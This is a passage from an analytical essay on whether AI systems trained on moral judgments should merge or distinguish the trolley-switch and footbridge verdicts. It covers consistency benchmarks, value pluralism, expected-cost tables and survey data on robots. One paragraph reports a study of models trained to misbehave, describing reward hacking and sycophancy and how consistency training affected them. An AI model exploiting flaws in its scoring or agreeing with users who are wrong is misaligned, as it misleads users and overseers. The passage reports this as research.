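All the published results above come from finished models, so they show which verdicts a model gives but not whether a preference for simple rules produced them. If o3-mini often permits both acts, the cause could be a simplicity preference, the examples in its training data, the people who rated its answers, or the way it learned to reason. A model might reject the push because it learned a moral distinction or because safety training discouraged it from endorsing violence. Parameter count does not measure a simplicity preference either, since larger models usually also have different training data and further training.

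Examining a trained model's internal activity doesn't settle the matter. Dasdan and colleagues recorded which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were most active during moral questions. Neurons described as related to ethics ranked higher for the trolley prompts than for most others, but the study could not show that these neurons influenced the verdicts. Sauter and Schirmer altered models' internal activity, which made the models' judgments more or less sensitive to context. This shows that the activity affects the judgments, but not why training produced it.

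To isolate the effect of simplicity, researchers would have to train several models from the same starting point on the same judgments, changing only the strength of the penalty for complexity. If the penalty causes merging, the gap between the verdicts on new stories should shrink as the penalty grows. If the penalty is a kind that matters less as data accumulate, the gap should widen again with more judgments. Small networks like Guarini's would be a good place to start, because researchers can choose every training case and repeat the training many times.

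## Choosing between merging, keeping and leaving the question open

An experiment that isolated the effect of simplicity would show designers how to make a learner merge the two verdicts or keep them apart, but designers would still have to decide which they wanted. That decision depends partly on how much consistency is worth, and researchers who study language models disagree about its worth.

### Inconsistency as a defect

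Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so some researchers measure whether a model agrees with itself instead of whether it is right. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 moral questions, had a language model write five paraphrases of each, and collected answers from 11 models. For each answer, they generated a "rule of thumb", a short moral principle that the answer seems to follow. A model scores close to 1 if its answers to the paraphrases, or the rules behind them, have similar meanings. The highest score was 0.681. Telling GPT-3.5 which rule of thumb to follow raised its score from 0.438 to 0.548.

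*Incoherent by Design?* uses formal logic instead. The researchers asked three models to answer as a deontologist, a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist, and gave them three versions of each moral question. They translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden, and checked pairs of answers for contradictions. For some combinations of question and ethical tradition, up to 78% of the pairs were contradictory.

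Neither method would flag the usual trolley verdicts as inconsistent. *SaGE* compares answers to paraphrases of one question, so a model could get a perfect score by always permitting the switch and always rejecting the push. In modal logic, the two verdicts don't contradict each other unless the model has also endorsed a principle such as "any act that leaves more people alive is permissible". *TrolleyBench* goes further by adding clarifying and contradictory follow-up questions to its dilemmas, but a model that can cite a relevant difference between the cases could still answer them consistently.

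In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) say stability is not enough, because they think a coherent policy ignores changes that don't matter morally and responds to those that do. They tested nine models as agents in three simulated jobs, with five wordings and five levels of stakes. Rewording alone changed the rate at which a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points.

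In one of the jobs, a customer asks a financial company's agent about its data policies, and the agent can either answer or send a link. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered and Kimi K2.6 usually sent the link, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80 for coherence. Similarly, a learner could score well for coherence whether it permitted both trolley acts, forbade both or distinguished them.

Tests like these can still catch faults that a learner should avoid whichever of the three positions it takes. For instance, a learner that would push the man to save five people, refuse to push him to save ten, and push him to save twenty has no sensible policy. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for such reversals by making an outcome better in seven steps and comparing each version with the same alternative. GPT-5.4 preferred the outcome at least as often after each improvement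 as before it in only 41% of the sequences, or 59% with reasoning turned on. They argue that we can't trust an agent if knowing its choice in one situation doesn't help us predict its choice in another. This is a good reason to want predictable verdicts, but a learner can predictably approve of pulling the switch and reject pushing the man.

Designers who train a model for consistency have to choose between merging the two verdicts and keeping them apart. In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose scoring a model's answers in groups. They argue that specifying how answers should relate is often easier than specifying the right answer to each question. The designers specify which inputs are related and how their outputs should correspond, and the model loses a point whenever the outputs don't correspond that way.

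That is plausible for paraphrases. For the trolley cases, declaring the inputs related means accepting the disputed premise that they are alike in every relevant respect. Suppose designers do so, and the model approves of the switch 95% of the time and of the push 10% of the time. If it answers the two questions independently, its answers will differ with probability

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

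The probability falls to 0.095 whether the model approves of each act 95% of the time or only 5% of the time. The consistency score therefore gives no reason to prefer permitting both to forbidding both. Pres and colleagues warn that a model may avoid contradictions by becoming overly conservative, which here could mean forbidding both acts.

Training a model to be consistent can also entrench a mistake. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven training methods to models they had trained to misbehave. The methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, in 63% of runs. They reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, in only 25%, and usually made it worse. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a stable pattern, whereas reward hacking takes many forms.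 In models that already had instruction training, the average effect on sycophancy was close to zero. These methods make a model agree with itself across samples and wordings, not across different moral cases. Still, if rejecting the push were a mistake, it would be a stable one, and such training might well strengthen it.

### Consistency that reasons can override

In *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* (2026), Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues question the assumption that language models should be morally consistent. They separate six notions of moral consistency and argue that each has cases where inconsistency is justified and desirable. They would keep consistency as a norm but let a model depart from it when it has a recognizable moral or contextual reason and makes that reason transparent. They consider recent benchmarks misguided for treating consistency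 as good without qualification. Pres co-wrote both position papers, which are compatible if designers penalise only inconsistencies that lack a good reason.

For the trolley pair, this proposal moves the dispute to what counts as a good reason. "The plan would use the man's body" is a recognizable moral reason. "The agent would use his muscles" probably isn't, since many people reject it once they notice its influence. But if using someone's body does matter morally, the two cases differ in a relevant way, and a learner that judges them differently isn't inconsistent. Only a learner that can't find a relevant difference and wants to keep both verdicts anyway needs permission to be inconsistent, and it couldn't be transparent about its reason because it wouldn't have one.

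The demand for transparency is more useful because it lets other people test the stated reason on further cases, as the loop case tested the models based on an objection to using people.

### Values that need not form a system

Queloz (2025) raises a deeper challenge to merging in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that models can overcome errors in their training data because truths form a "relatively simple web" and lies don't fit into it. Queloz thinks this works for subjects like geography. If New York is east of San Francisco, a model could infer that San Francisco is west of New York, or that a conflicting claim is false.

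Queloz doubts that truths about values must fit together as truths about geography do. According to value pluralists, there are several basic values, they often conflict, and no common scale measures them all. On this view, when kindness favours one act and truthfulness another, both considerations may be sound, whereas at least one of two conflicting beliefs about geography must be wrong. The agent has to judge which consideration matters more in the situation.

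Queloz quotes a 1978 essay by David Wiggins and Bernard Williams, who call the search for the "simplest theory" of morality "nearly meaningless". They argue that a simple equation in physics may describe an independent reality behind the measurements, but that morality has no such hidden level. This adds to the earlier doubts about whether simplicity is evidence of moral truth. Zhao rested the most natural defence of simple theories on moral realism, but even realism may not be enough to justify preferring them. Queloz notes that the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell rejects systematic moral theory and holds that this is compatible with realism about values.

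In the footbridge case, saving the five counts in favour of pushing the man, and respect for him counts against it. A pluralist can accept both considerations without treating their conflict as a sign of error. This undermines any argument for merging the verdicts that starts from the conflict among our values.

However, it does not show that the two verdicts should differ. Similar considerations conflict in the switch case, and we can still ask why saving the five should take priority there but not in the footbridge case. Queloz holds that judgments of importance can rest on reasons even without a common scale, so a pluralist should be able to offer some answer. A pluralist who found the reasons equally strong in both cases would merge the verdicts.

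Pluralism also creates a problem for the learner. If values don't form a system, the learner can't safely infer its verdict on a new case from its verdicts on similar ones. Queloz concludes that we should rely less on language models to deliberate for us about what to do.

### What each error would cost

A designer who remains uncertain can compare the consequences of merging the verdicts if the cases differ morally with those of keeping them apart if they don't. How serious each mistake is depends on which acts the learner wrongly permits or forbids.

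Suppose, purely for illustration, that a designer assigns a 30% probability to the view that both acts are permissible, 45% to the view that only the switch is, and 25% to the view that neither is. Wrongly forbidding an act counts as a loss of 4 units, because four more people die than necessary. Wrongly permitting one counts as a loss of 6 units, for the wrong done to the victim after allowing for the lives saved. The learner will face cases like the switch and cases like the push equally often.

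| Policy | Cost if both acts are permissible (30%) | Cost if only the switch is (45%) | Cost if neither is (25%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit both | 0 | 6 | 12 | 5.7 |
| Keep the difference | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Forbid both | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4.2 |

Keeping the difference has the lowest expected cost. To see where the decision flips, we can consider each act separately. Let *q* be the probability that an act is permissible, *a* the cost of wrongly permitting it and *b* the cost of wrongly forbidding it. Permitting it has the lower expected cost if (1 − *q*)*a* < *qb*, which means that

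*q* > *a* / (*a* + *b*) = 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6.

The switch passes this test because its probability of being permissible is 30% + 45% = 75%. The push fails because its probability is 30%. The designer should permit both acts if the probability for the push rises above 60%, and forbid both if the probability for the switch falls below 60%.

The decision can also change with the loss assigned to each kind of error. With the original probabilities, forbidding both acts has the lowest expected loss if wrongly permitting an act counts for more than 12 units, three times as much as wrongly forbidding one. Permitting both has the lowest expected loss if wrongly permitting an act counts for less than about 1.7 units. Someone who counts only deaths will therefore reach a different decision from someone who thinks a wrongful killing is much worse than a failure to rescue, even if they agree on all the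 probabilities.

Keeping the two verdicts apart can have the lowest expected loss even when the distinction is probably not real. Suppose there is a 50% probability that both acts are permissible, 15% that only the switch is, and 35% that neither is. The switch then has a 65% chance of being permissible and the push 50%. The expected loss is 4.1 for permitting only the switch, 4.6 for forbidding both and 5.1 for permitting both, so the designer should still permit only the switch. This policy is a compromise that avoids the worst mistakes, and its low expected loss is not evidence that the distinction is real.

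The example leaves out what the learner would do in other cases. If it permits both acts because it has learned to save the greater number by any means, it may also approve of a surgeon who kills a visitor for his organs. A false distinction can also cause errors in other cases. If a learner that separated the two cases by muscular force were put in charge of a machine, it would count nearly everything it did as being like the switch, because software has no muscles, and it might treat killing by remote control too lightly.

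Wrongly keeping the verdicts apart is also easier to correct than wrongly merging them. Designers who keep the original judgments of each case can merge the verdicts later if a better argument appears, but if they store only a merged label, they can't recover the difference without asking people again.

### Between merging and keeping

**Keeping both verdicts with a stated reason** suits a designer who is convinced by the objection to using people. The designer then has to apply the same reason to the loop and trapdoor cases, and allow exceptions where it doesn't hold, such as when the man on the footbridge asks the agent to push him.

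Models can be poor at recognising such exceptions. Libert and colleagues tested this by adding information that removed the conflict from their scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had consistently answered a customer's questions about data policies, and it kept answering after the legal team reported errors in the documents and the customer asked to read the policy online. Libert and colleagues warn that training for high coherence scores could encourage rigid rule-following, and they recommend using the scores to evaluate models rather than to reward them.

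**Spreading confidence over rival principles** avoids declaring one of them correct. The expected-cost calculation does this by weighting each view by its probability. But it needs a common scale for wrongful killings and failed rescues, and value pluralists say we may not have one. The probabilities are also hard to justify, since we can't tell from the judgments in the training data whether the distinction is real or a shared bias.

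An uncertain learner should give one verdict and report how uncertain it is, rather than choose at random. If it gave the push a 30% chance of being permissible and therefore approved of it in 30% of its answers, it would treat identical cases differently. Libert and colleagues measure this with a decisiveness score. When a model chooses an action at the same rate *p* throughout, the score is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 if the model always or never chooses the action and 0 if it does so half the time. At 30%, the score is 0.16.

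**Referring the case to people** fits Queloz's view that practical deliberation requires human agency. Libert and colleagues count consistent deferral as decisive, so a model that always waits for a person's decision would not lose points for it. In a trolley case, though, if nobody answers in time, waiting has the same result as refusing to act. Referral is more useful when someone asks for advice or designs a system in advance.

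The value of consulting people also depends on how much it would improve the decision. In the original example, keeping the two verdicts apart had an expected loss of 2.7 units. If consulting people would prevent a third of that loss, it would be worthwhile only if the delay and effort lost less than 0.9 units. People's answers also change with the order in which they see the cases, so the designer would have to choose carefully what to show them.

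### Whose verdicts a learner should copy

Most evidence about the asymmetry comes from asking what a human may do. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked whether people apply the same standards to robots and to the engineers who program them. Each of 1,002 American adults read one version of a story in which a runaway mine train will kill the four miners aboard unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. The table gives the percentage who approved.

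| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A human repairman | 71.1 | 73.1 |
| A repair robot | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| A repair robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to divert the train | 62.9 | 65.3 |

People judged the repairman and the robot about equally, but were stricter when the story mentioned the engineers. Agreement that the train should be diverted was 10.4 points lower for the programmed robot than for the robot described without its programmers (*p* = 0.008), and 13.4 points lower for the engineers (*p* = 0.001). The differences from the repairman were smaller and not statistically significant. The corresponding drops in permissibility were eight to nine points and close to the usual threshold for significance.

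Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may accept a tragic choice in an emergency but object to making it a standing rule for all future cases. Or they may object to leaving such decisions to a machine at all. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and both could be.

Every robot has designers, so the two descriptions of the robot could apply to the same machine. The lower approval could be a framing effect, which a learner that copies these verdicts should ignore. It could also be an improvement, if mentioning the engineers reminded people that someone had chosen a general policy in advance. Designers do choose such a policy, with time to think and many future cases to consider. This is a reason to ask people what engineers should program a machine to do, instead of assuming that their verdicts on a bystander also apply to the machine.

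Most people approved of turning the switch in all four versions, so the stricter standard would not reverse the usual verdict on that case. But it weakens the case for permitting both acts, and a designer who already doubted that turning the switch was permissible might now forbid both.

The experiment had no footbridge case, so it can't show whether the gap between the verdicts should be different for machines. Chen and Xie cite a 2023 study by Chu and Liu in which more people thought a robot should sacrifice someone as a means than thought a human should. People might therefore want a smaller gap for robots, although mentioning engineers could change that too. A survey that asked people about both the switch and the footbridge in all four versions would show whether they want machines to draw the same distinction they draw for themselves.
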